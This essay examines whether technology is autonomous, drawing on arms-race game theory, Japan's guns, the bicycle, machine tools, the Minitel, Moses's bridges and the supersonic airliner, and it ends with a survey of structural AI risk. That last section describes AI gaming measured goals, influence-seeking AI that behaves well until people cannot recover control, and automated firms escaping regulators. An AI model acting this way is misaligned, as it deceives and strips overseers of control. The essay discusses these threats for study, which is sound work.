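Suppose the people of two neighbouring states each enjoy 10 units of welfare a year. Having a new weapon lowers the welfare of a state's people by 4 units a year, through taxes and lost liberties. A state that has the weapon when its neighbour does not can take 6 units a year from the neighbour. If both have it, neither can take anything, and both still lose the 4 units. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first state's welfare.

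| | Second state holds back | Second state adopts |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| First state adopts | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 12 by adopting and 10 by holding back. If the second adopts, the first gets 6 by adopting and 4 by holding back. The first state therefore does better by adopting in either case, and so does the second. Both adopt and get 6, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if nobody in either state admires the weapon or misunderstands what it will do to them.

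An agreement can change the result if somebody enforces it. Suppose a stronger power fines any state that adopts the weapon 3 units a year. A state that adopts alone now gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by holding back. A state that adopts alongside its neighbour gets 3, less than the 4 it would get by holding back, so both states hold back. Any fine above 2 units would be enough, but if inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to exceed 4.

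Most states have no stronger power above them, but they can still punish a cheat by adopting the weapon themselves. If this takes them a year, the cheat gains 2 units in the first year and then loses 4 in every later year, because both states are down to 6. A government that thinks even two years ahead will not adopt the weapon. But the threat is useless if one year's lead is enough to conquer the neighbour.

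The result also changes if adopting alone brings a smaller gain. Suppose the fighting destroys half of what the adopter tries to seize, so it gains only 3 units while its neighbour still loses 6. Adopting alone now gives 9, so a state that expects its neighbour to hold back will hold back too. But if it expects its neighbour to adopt, it will also adopt, since adopting gives it 6 and holding back gives it 4. The outcome depends on what each state believes about the other, so inspectors can help just by truthfully reporting that neither is building the weapon.

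### Foresight and elimination

Both governments in this example see what is coming and adapt. Competition can also select technologies when people foresee nothing. Rivals conquer or buy out groups that use weaker methods, and other people copy winners more often than losers. Dafoe connected foresight with elimination through the idea of "vicarious selection". Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from a crash, and governments can learn from other countries' defeats.

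The two processes can produce the same share of firms using a technology. Suppose 20 of 100 weaving firms use power looms, and ten years later half of all weaving firms do. Perhaps 30 of the hand-weaving firms bought power looms, or 60 of them closed. A list of the firms' names from both years would show which happened.

Ancient DNA shows that the first farmers of central Europe descended mostly from people who had lived in Anatolia, in modern Turkey. Farming reached central Europe mainly because farmers had many children and moved, and much less because local foragers took it up. It could therefore spread without making anybody healthier.

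For states, the order of events is usually the best evidence of whether methods changed through foresight or elimination. A government that acts on foresight will reform before it loses a war, and its papers will mention the rival it fears. If change comes through elimination, governments will keep their old methods until they are themselves replaced. The historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, so elimination was certainly possible, although marriages and treaties also merged some of them.

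Successful foresight is hard to detect, because if everybody adapts in time, nobody is conquered. Dafoe admitted that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could then explain the same behaviour equally well. One way to check would be to compare countries with similar beliefs but different neighbours. If competition matters, the countries with more dangerous neighbours should adopt new weapons sooner.

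### Japan's guns

Dafoe's main historical case was Japan under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, had made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). The Nippon Foundation traces Perrin's interest to his service in the Korean War. He learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before American troops did, and wondered why the samurai of popular imagination carried only swords.

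According to Perrin, the Japanese acquired European guns in 1543 and used them heavily in their civil wars, but after 1637 they stopped using them for more than 200 years and went back to the sword. Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that an episode in a closed, feudal country during a long peace could prove so much.

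Japanese historians have since rejected the story itself. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects their evidence, including surveys by the lords who governed Japan's domains. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, four years after they had supposedly given them up. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had only 200. The peasants mostly used their guns to hunt or to drive boar and deer from their crops. According to Galindo García's *Tools and regalia* (2026), warriors also kept their guns, carried them in processions and studied marksmanship as a martial art.

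The Japanese did make fewer guns and largely stopped improving them. The shogunate controlled production and paid the gunsmiths at one of the main centres whether or not they made anything. At Sakai, another centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 or fewer a year around 1700. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643 but kept their matchlocks, which used a smouldering cord to light the powder.

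Dafoe was therefore wrong when he told 80,000 Hours that the Japanese "lost the technology". But the corrected history fits his theory at least as well as Perrin's version did. Farmers kept their guns because they still needed to protect their crops from boars, while lords had little reason to pay for better weapons when nobody was fighting them.

The shogunate helped create the peace by making the lords spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. It acted as the stronger power that enforces an agreement, though some lords still cheated. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, published by Japan's transport ministry, the lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking in secret and then set up a hidden gun works.

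The sea protected Japan from foreign rivals, and those rivals may also have been less dangerous than Dafoe's account suggests. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that military innovation contributed little to European expansion before the Industrial Revolution, and that Europeans relied on local allies and deferred to powerful rulers. If he is right, Japan's old-fashioned guns put it in little danger from Europe until the nineteenth century.

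The danger became obvious in July 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Nineteen days later, the shogunate's chief official, Abe Masahiro, asked the Saga domain whether it could make about 200 iron cannons (The Japan Times, 2018). Saga Museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and the Modernization of Saga Domain* reports that Saga built a new furnace that year and agreed to make 50.

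Abe asked Saga because it already had a furnace for casting iron cannons, built in 1850. Lecture notes from the University of Tokyo date the introduction of Western gunnery to the period after the Opium War, in which Britain defeated China in 1842. Some Japanese had started to rearm after seeing what happened to China, although Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that everything changed on the day Perry arrived. Their early rearmament is good evidence for foresight, because no foreign army had invaded Japan.

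The evidence for elimination is weaker. *Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024) describes how Western small arms spread through Japan after 1853 and how the Japanese used them in the civil war of the 1860s. The Chōshū domain bought thousands of modern rifles, defeated the shogunate's army in 1866 and helped overthrow the shogunate in 1868. But the shogunate had also bought modern rifles and hired French officers to train its troops, so it was not defeated for refusing new weapons. Its enemies also had better allies, and several lords had declined to fight for the shogunate.

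### How lords and peasants avoided shooting each other

Japan also had rivals who owned guns but generally did not shoot at each other. Peasants under the Tokugawa often rose up to demand lower taxes. Enomoto reports that when they brought guns, they fired them as signals and did not aim at people. The lords generally did not shoot at the peasants either. The great exception was the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides used guns and government forces killed most of the rebels and their families. The shogunate then removed one of the local lords for failing to prevent the uprising.

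Neither peasants nor lords had much to gain by shooting first. The peasants wanted to pay less and rarely tried to get rid of their lord, and a lord who shot them would lose his claim to be a proper ruler. Either side could also retaliate quickly. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against peasants, but allowed it if the peasants had used guns themselves. Peasants who started shooting would therefore have lost this protection at once.

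Villages also controlled their own guns. In one case, villagers refused to let a man keep using his gun because they thought he was selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted. This control made it less likely that one angry man would start a battle. It became harder to maintain in the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became armed outlaws who belonged to no village.

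States, unlike lords and peasants, have no government above them. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. A defensive system offered each a fairly small advantage, because the other could overwhelm it by building more missiles. Both could also use satellites to watch for cheating. In 1983 the Americans spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to dismantle it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew. By then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so the Americans had less reason to fear its response.

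### Where competition decides little

Ellul's account lacked a reason for people to judge methods by the same measure, and competition supplies one. Armies that keep losing have to copy the winners' weapons, even if their generals would rather spend the money on better barracks. Competition therefore explains why people adopt methods they dislike and why very different societies adopt the same ones.

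The explanation becomes circular if "powerful" just means "whatever survived". To test it, a historian needs to estimate a technology's advantage before the contest, for example from a gun's range or a loom's hourly output. If societies with clearly inferior weapons regularly withstood well-armed, hostile neighbours for centuries, that would be evidence against Dafoe's explanation.

Competition also has little effect on a monopoly. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, built a telephone answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and its managers shelved the machine because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. A company with a strong rival would have had to worry that the rival would sell one first.

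Weak competition can leave people free to follow their own preferences for a long time. Dafoe used Britain's small local power stations as an example, and told 80,000 Hours that they lasted until the Second World War made them too expensive. In his 2015 paper he named the First World War instead, which is more plausible, since Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926. Even with the earlier date, the British kept their local systems for about forty years.

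Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain now has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion can hardly explain how it designs its cities. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a great deal, but thought politicians could still win support for reforms by warning about a foreign rival. Economic competition only partly replaces military competition. A city with ugly housing may lose some residents to a prettier one, but jobs and relatives keep most people where they are.

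Finally, competition cannot select between technologies that work equally well. Rivalry gave Tokyo and Osaka a good reason to want electricity, but it has never eliminated either city's power frequency, because neither gives factories a significant advantage.

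## Where human choice enters: objections and replies

Critics of the autonomous technology thesis think that people choose much more about their technology than the frequency of their electricity, and that Ellul missed this because he looked mainly at the designs that were adopted. In the early 1980s a group of sociologists and historians began to study how engineers, customers and officials settle on one design when several might work. They called their approach the social construction of technology.

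### What a bicycle was for

In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the approach its standard example, the bicycle. In the 1870s the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn. A wheel 1.5 metres across travelled 4.7 metres per turn. But the rider sat almost on top of it and could fly over the handlebars if he hit a stone. Athletic young men enjoyed the danger, while many women and older men thought the machine unusable. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the same bicycle was a "macho machine" to one group and an "unsafe machine" to another. Designers faced different problems depending on which group they wanted to please.

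John Boyd Dunlop patented an air-filled bicycle tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind the vibration, and they thought the tyre ugly. Once riders using it began to win races, the racers wanted it for its speed. Pinch and Bijker called this closure, meaning the groups stop arguing because each now thinks the design solves its problem.

The bicycle is good evidence against automatism of choice, since the groups had no common measure of a good machine, but it is weaker evidence that the outcome was open. If a chain turns a 75-centimetre rear wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, the bicycle travels 4.7 metres, as far as it would with a directly pedalled wheel twice that size. With reliable chains and air tyres, the low "safety" bicycle was both faster and safer than the high one, so the groups had little left to disagree about. Their disagreements explain how and when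 the design changed better than they explain which design won.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The American historian David Noble studied a case in which the losing design would have left different people in charge. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. Until the 1940s a skilled machinist guided the cut with cranks and levers, watching and listening as he worked. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways of automating this work. One was record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947. A machinist still supplied the skill by making the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then replayed the tape to make identical parts.

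In numerical control, programmers turned the engineer's drawing into a mathematical description of the cutter's path and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first machine three years later.

Industry showed little interest in numerical control, and by 1953 only one machine-tool builder had put its own money into it. In 1955 supporters of the technology persuaded the Air Force to change its specifications for the machine tools it was stockpiling. The Air Force then paid for more than 100 of the new machines in its contractors' factories and for the contractors to learn to use them. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the technology.

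The Air Force also wanted a single programming language, APT, that could control a cutter along five axes. Aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, and their staff resisted APT. Senior managers overruled them because Air Force contracts repaid the companies' costs and added a profit, which gave the companies little reason to economise. Small firms, which made up 83 per cent of the metalworking industry in 1971, had no such contracts and found the machines hard to afford.

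Noble thought that managers also preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from the shop floor. Managers were certainly worried about labor. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011) quotes Charles Wilson, General Electric's president, who summed up America's problems in 1946 as "Russia abroad, labor at home".

Record-playback, however, had technical faults at first, and it could only repeat what a machinist had already done. Parsons wanted to cut curves that were very difficult to cut accurately by hand, so the Air Force had a good technical reason to prefer numerical control for wing panels. Noble's argument is much stronger for ordinary workshops, which made simpler parts. Record-playback might have served them well, but it did not receive the $62 million of development money that went to numerical control.

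Readers disagreed sharply about *Forces of Production*, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. In an exchange with James Fallows in The New York Review of Books, Kuttner, who ran a tooling company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the machines in use. Most were in small workshops, where he thought they made the work more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. By then computers were far cheaper than in the 1950s, so small firms could now afford a design that had suited large contractors.

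Noble had partly allowed for this. He wrote that the people in power choose a design, but struggles on the shop floor then decide how people use it, often contrary to what the designers expected. He also thought alternative designs would last only if relations between workers and owners changed first. He therefore disagreed with Ellul less than it seems. Both thought a machinist in 1955 had almost no influence over machine tools. Noble blamed the people who did have influence, while Ellul would have said they too were following technique.

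*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) retells a case that is harder for Ellul. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings than his skilled moulders did, at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then unskilled men had replaced the moulders who had organised the union, and the union was gone. Ellul could call the machines an efficient technique for breaking a union, but then "efficient" means only that McCormick got what he wanted.

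### People nobody consulted

Although Winner used such cases himself, he criticised the sociologists who specialised in them. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he objected that they studied the "relevant social groups" around a design without asking who decides which groups are relevant. In his view, their histories tended to omit people who had no voice or had been deliberately excluded, as well as choices that nobody had put forward. He also complained that they said little about how people lived with a design once it was settled.

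Winner's 1980 essay uses the mechanical tomato harvester as an example. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine and bred tougher tomatoes to withstand it. Each harvester cost more than $50,000 and reduced costs by five to seven dollars a ton. If the saving was $6 a ton before paying for the machine, a grower had to harvest about 8,300 tons to recover the price. That would take less than two years at 5,000 tons a year and almost seventeen at 500. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

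No one seems to have planned this. Winner cited two researchers who concluded that the machine's developers did not want to concentrate the industry. A historian could leave out farmworkers entirely and still describe accurately how engineers, plant breeders and large growers agreed on the design.

Winner was a little unfair to Pinch and Bijker, who did consider women who found the high bicycle impractical and even people who hated cyclists. Their method can include outsiders if the historian looks for them, as Noble did with machinists. Choices that nobody put forward are harder to study because they leave few records. But Winner was right about consequences, because showing that some people chose a design doesn't show that the people who had to live with it had any control.

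### Whether talk of autonomy protects the owners

Marxists draw a different lesson from machine tools and tomatoes, arguing that technology looks autonomous because its owners find that appearance useful. A manager who wants more control over workers can avoid an argument by saying that the new system requires it. Noble wrote that technological determinism had long supported capitalism by "lending to domination the sanction of destiny". On this view, what Winner called technological imperatives and reverse adaptation are only signs of what the ruling class wants.

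Winner answered that anyone who took over a modern society, whatever their class, would have to do much the same things to keep its technical systems running and growing. He accepted that owners have interests, but thought a theory based only on those interests could not explain why a change of owners made so little difference to people's working lives.

Revolutionary Russia was his test case. In *State and Revolution*, written in 1917, Lenin expected workers to take control of production within 24 hours of overthrowing the capitalists. He thought capitalism had made accounting so simple that anyone who could read and knew basic arithmetic could do it, and that everybody would take a turn at administration. The engineers would carry on as before, but would obey armed workers. But Lenin also agreed with Friedrich Engels that factories, railways and ships could not run without subordination,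 and wrote that modern industry needed the strictest discipline.

In 1918, after taking power, Lenin wrote that the Soviet republic must "at all costs" adopt whatever was valuable in the methods of capitalist countries, including Frederick Taylor's. Taylor was an American engineer who timed workers' movements and had managers prescribe the fastest way to do each job. Lenin thought the system combined brutal exploitation with great scientific achievements, and he wanted Russians to study it, teach it and adapt it. In 1920 he told a youth congress that they could build a communist society only after electrifying the whole country.

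Winner thought this programme was bound to conflict with workers' control. If workers voted for a slower or less productive factory, Lenin would have to either override their vote or accept the lower output. Lenin hoped that technical progress would eventually abolish the division of labour, but Winner pointed out that larger and more complex systems had mostly increased it. He concluded that the Soviet Union had achieved growth and military strength while forgetting its original aims.

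### Necessity or a decision

Winner said it would be absurd to attribute Soviet policy to technology alone, because war, economic crisis and the leaders' personalities also affected it. Even with that caveat, the case is weaker evidence than he needed. Almost nobody depended on the Soviet grid yet, as with the space shuttle, since most Russians had no electricity in 1920. Lenin was choosing to build it and had to persuade people that it was worth the sacrifice.

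The case for necessity is even weaker for Taylor's methods. A power station needs someone to balance supply and demand, but it can still run if workers help decide how to do their jobs. Other Bolsheviks made this argument at the time. In 1918 the Left Communists opposed Taylor's system and the return of managerial authority, and in 1920 and 1921 the Workers' Opposition wanted the trade unions to run industry. The Communist Party rejected the group's programme at its congress in March 1921 and banned organised factions. Because Lenin's opponents lost politically, their way of running factories was never tested.

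Yugoslavia later tried something closer to what they wanted. From 1950, elected workers' councils had legal authority over factories that used much the same machines as factories elsewhere, and industry grew quickly for many years. Researchers often found that managers and engineers dominated the councils because they knew more than the workers. This supports a modest version of Winner's claim, that complicated machinery gives experts an advantage whoever owns it but does not force a government to abolish the councils.

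The Soviet case doesn't clearly refute the Marxists either. They can answer that a new ruling group of party officials replaced the capitalists and had its own reasons to want obedient workers. Winner thought that Lenin's engineers might become such a class. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need a country where, unlike in Russia, workers really did govern for a long time and still chose Taylor's methods.

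### Feenberg and the Minitel

Feenberg accepts more of Ellul's argument than most critics do. He agrees that technology is not neutral, and that people who adopt a tool unknowingly make many other choices. He groups Ellul with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that modern technology turns nature and people into "standing reserves", or raw material. But Feenberg rejects essentialism, the attempt to derive a whole theory of modern history from a few abstract features of technical action. He applies the word to Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas, another German philosopher, but it also fits Ellul when Ellul derives everything from efficiency.

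Feenberg complains that Heidegger's theory is too abstract to distinguish electricity from atom bombs. If all modern technology has the same essence, a better design cannot help, and people can only wait for a spiritual change. Habermas thinks people can also try to keep technical ways of thinking out of family life and public debate, but he too leaves no room for changing the technology itself.

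Feenberg admits that it is easy to give examples of cultural difference that settle nothing. If the Japanese and the Americans end up disagreeing only about sushi and hamburgers, Ellul has more or less won. He therefore has to show that people can change what a technical system is for. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg describes his later approach, which combines studies of particular designs and public controversies with a general criticism of technological civilisation.

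His best-known example is the Minitel, a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that the French telephone service began giving to its customers for free in the early 1980s. Officials wanted to modernise the country by giving people information, such as telephone numbers and train times. In Strasbourg, users of an early service discovered how to message one another through a feature meant for technical help. Companies copied the idea, and soon many people were chatting under false names, often about sex. In the summer of 1985, heavy traffic caused the national data network to break down.

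People changed the Minitel system to suit what they wanted, which is the opposite of reverse adaptation. They succeeded partly because the terminals could already send text, so nobody had to rebuild anything, and because the telephone service earned money from every minute of conversation. Machinists who preferred record-playback, by contrast, needed new machines and had to persuade managers who expected to be worse off with them.

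Minitel users also gained very little power. They changed what people did on the network, but officials and companies still set its prices and rules. If democratising a technology means taking part in decisions about it, the movement of disabled Americans in the 1970s is a better example. Buses, pavements and buildings had kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had not thought about their needs. The movement campaigned for their rights, and Winner reported in 1980 that people were redesigning and rebuilding a range of such things.

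### Bridges, buses and bombs

By 1980 Winner had moved closer to these critics. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* he divided technologies into two kinds. Some, such as the machine tools and the tomato harvester, are flexible, so a different design would have given power to different people. Others are inherently political because they require, or at least strongly favour, a particular form of authority. His clearest case was the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that even a democracy has to keep it under a strict chain of command.

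Winner's most famous example of a flexible technology was the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. He took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, the official who built the roads. According to Caro, Moses had the bridges made too low for twelve-foot buses so that poor and black people who relied on buses could not easily reach his park at Jones Beach. If so, the effects of his prejudice would last long after he had lost his job.

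In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that the story about Moses's low bridges rested on two interviews Caro conducted decades later. Lee Koppelman, a planner, had measured a bridge with a yardstick and found it eleven feet high at the kerb. Only Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, claimed to know what Moses intended. Joerges also pointed out that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so higher bridges would not have let the buses in. Long Island also had ordinary roads and a railway.

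Later evidence partly supports Caro. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an extract from a Washington Post article, reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella doubted the story until he compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. But the historian Kenneth Jackson says that the landscape architect in charge of their design attributed the height to cost. Low bridges are cheaper, so Campanella's measurements cannot establish Moses's motive.

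Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied to critics that he had never been mainly concerned with Moses's intentions. He doubted Winner's claim about artefacts in general, not just the bridges. In his view, the power of a built object lies in the rules about who may use it, and its shape matters only rarely and in trivial ways. He was right that the ban on buses was enough to keep them off the parkways.

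But a bridge is harder to change than a rule. If New York had lifted the ban in 1960, twelve-foot buses still would not have fitted under eleven-foot bridges, and the state would have had to rebuild many of them. The height of the bridges alone could have kept buses off the road for decades. So even if Caro was wrong about Moses, Winner is still right that designers can make a policy expensive to reverse, whether or not they mean to.

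Winner's claims about inherently political technologies are harder to defend for technologies other than the atomic bomb. He feared that if countries recycled plutonium as reactor fuel, the risk of theft would lead to secret surveillance, informers and perhaps martial law. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since 1987. It has armed escorts and checks the backgrounds of people who handle the plutonium, but its governments still leave office when they lose elections. The fuel requires strict security within the industry, but it has not required an authoritarian state.

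Like Hughes and Collingridge, Winner thought that people have the most choice about a technology when it is new. He thought the only important decision about inherently political technologies is whether to adopt them.

### Three ways to refuse

Ellul, Mumford and Winner each suggested how people might refuse a technology. Around 1980 Ellul recommended an ethics of "non-power", in which people decide not to do something they are able to do, and stop treating what is possible as a reason to act. This is a clear rule for an individual, but a government that follows it alone may lose to a rival that does not. Ellul never solved that problem.

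Mumford preferred withdrawal. He admired Henry Thoreau, who moved to a cabin by Walden Pond, and he hoped that many small acts of abstention would weaken the megamachine. Withdrawal is easiest when a person can still manage without the technology. It achieves little against pollution or noise, which affect people whether or not they use the technology that causes it.

At the end of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner proposed something more practical, an "epistemological Luddism" named after the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. People would agree to disconnect themselves from a device or system for a time to learn what it did to them. They could find out which habits depended on it and which they missed, and then decide whether to reconnect it, change it or leave it off. Winner also wanted new technologies to be intelligible to non-experts, easy to alter and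 unlikely to make people dependent.

The Dutch carried out something like this by accident in the winter of 1973–74, when an oil shortage led their government to ban driving on Sundays. People walked and cycled on empty motorways. They learned what a day of rest without cars was like, but not how they would get to work without them. Such experiments are also too dangerous for some systems, such as a hospital's electricity supply.

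### How Congress stopped the supersonic airliner

The American supersonic airliner is a good test of these remedies because people did refuse it. President Kennedy announced the project in 1963, Boeing won the contract to design the aircraft, and the government paid most of the cost. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, a few days after a similar vote in the House of Representatives. The House tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused again.

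Very little of this opposition looks like non-power. Some opponents questioned whether anyone needed to travel so fast, but the coalition also included economists who thought the aircraft would lose money and people who disliked the noise. Many opponents were happy to fly in ordinary jets. Ellul's usual reply, that people had merely chosen a more efficient technique, fits the economists but not the residents who wanted to sleep, because they weren't choosing between aircraft.

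Withdrawal would have failed against supersonic airliners, because their loud boom reaches everyone beneath the flight path, including people who never buy a ticket. The opponents won by campaigning politically. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and its members wrote letters, bought advertisements and lobbied Congress.

Winner's remedy of unplugging a system to learn what it did comes closest. Here, though, the government tested a harm before the system existed. For six months in 1964, military jets produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City. At the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The government had hoped to show that people would get used to the noise, but the tests gave opponents some of their best evidence.

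Timing also helped, because no airline was flying the aircraft yet, no airport had been rebuilt for it, and no passengers had arranged their lives around it. Boeing's workers did depend on the project, and thousands lost their jobs. Supporters warned that the British and French would take the market with Concorde. Concorde never made a fortune, but if it had, Congress would probably have come under great pressure to change its mind.

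The airliner's opponents had another advantage that Noble's machinists lacked. The airliner needed a new appropriation from Congress every year, so senators had to vote on it in public. The Air Force, by contrast, changed its specifications for machine tools within a stockpiling budget. Few machinists can have known that anyone was making a decision, so a right to refuse it would have been of little use to them.

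Even a successful refusal may not last. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban, a few months after an American company flew a supersonic test aircraft. The company's engineers say the aircraft can fly slightly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, so opponents of supersonic flight now need a different argument from the one that won in 1971.

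## What writing on structural AI risk reuses and what it lacks

Congress could stop the supersonic airliner because one government was paying for it and no passenger depended on it yet. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think AI would be much harder to refuse, because thousands of companies and officials would each adopt it gradually and for sensible reasons. They worry about structural AI risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse.

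### Structure, accident and misuse

In 2019 most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, and misuse, such as a terrorist using a drone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed asking whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person had behaved differently. If not, the cause lies in the situation everyone faced. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

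Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main case was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better vision software would not have removed these pressures. But the crash was also partly an ordinary accident by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test, because the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone and the pedestrian might have lived if the driver had been watching the road.

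AI can also change the situation itself. If it helped Russia find American missile submarines, American leaders might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis. A nuclear war could then start without any AI system malfunctioning or firing a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this kind of effect with the railways of 1914, as Winner had, though they noted that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

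### Measured goals and companies without managers

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose control. One starts from machine learning, in which a computer tries many actions and keeps those that score best. This works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for goals they cannot.

Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and so reduce reports by about 80. A longer complaint form would prevent no burglaries but would discourage 200 victims from reporting. If the police judge an AI system's suggestions by reported crime, the form will look two and a half times as successful as the patrols. Christiano expected people to notice such tricks at first and improve their measures. Eventually the tricks would become too complicated for people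 to detect, so people would use AI to look for them and would need some measure to judge that AI too.

The other danger comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce such systems by accident, though Christiano did not know how often it would. They would be hard to detect, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence, and they could go on behaving well until people depended too heavily on automation to recover if it failed. This danger is only partly structural, because some of the systems would have aims of their own.

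In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells stories in which no single person or machine is to blame. In the main one, companies buy software that first helps their managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and they sell people goods so cheaply that nobody can prove any harm in court. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people want to stop the companies, too many people depend on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

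Critch told this story in several versions, all with the same ending. Companies automate management first in one and engineering first in another, and the banks either fall behind or automate themselves. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches much the same result whoever takes each step. Critch wrote all the versions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the process is robust. But he does explain that competition to produce more keeps it going. He also declined to treat the process as an agent, so he largely avoids Elster's objection to explanations based on what a system "needs". *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects Critch's idea with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

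### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In the paper's view, people have kept these institutions fairly responsive partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly by doing the work, because an institution that cannot run without people has to keep them alive, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

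In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. People buy coffee with their wages, and companies sell it because people can pay. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what people want. Employers would have strong reasons to switch to AI. They can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a new doctor needs years of training, and they pay payroll taxes on people but not on software. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer qualified applicants and lead them to automate sooner.

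Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose people spend 70 units a year in an economy of 100. Automation then expands the economy to 1,400 units, while people's spending doubles to 140, so their share falls from 70 per cent to 10 per cent. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy, they can afford only a seventh as much land as before.

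The argument about culture is less secure. Ideas that ruined their believers have tended to die out with them, which limited their harm. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit will disappear once AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. Their example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that AI systems can sustain a culture without people.

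The most original part of the paper is about what happens when people use one institution to correct another. Suppose machines have taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they cannot threaten to stop working. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, which may win them laws that increase their profits further.

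### What the reference lists show

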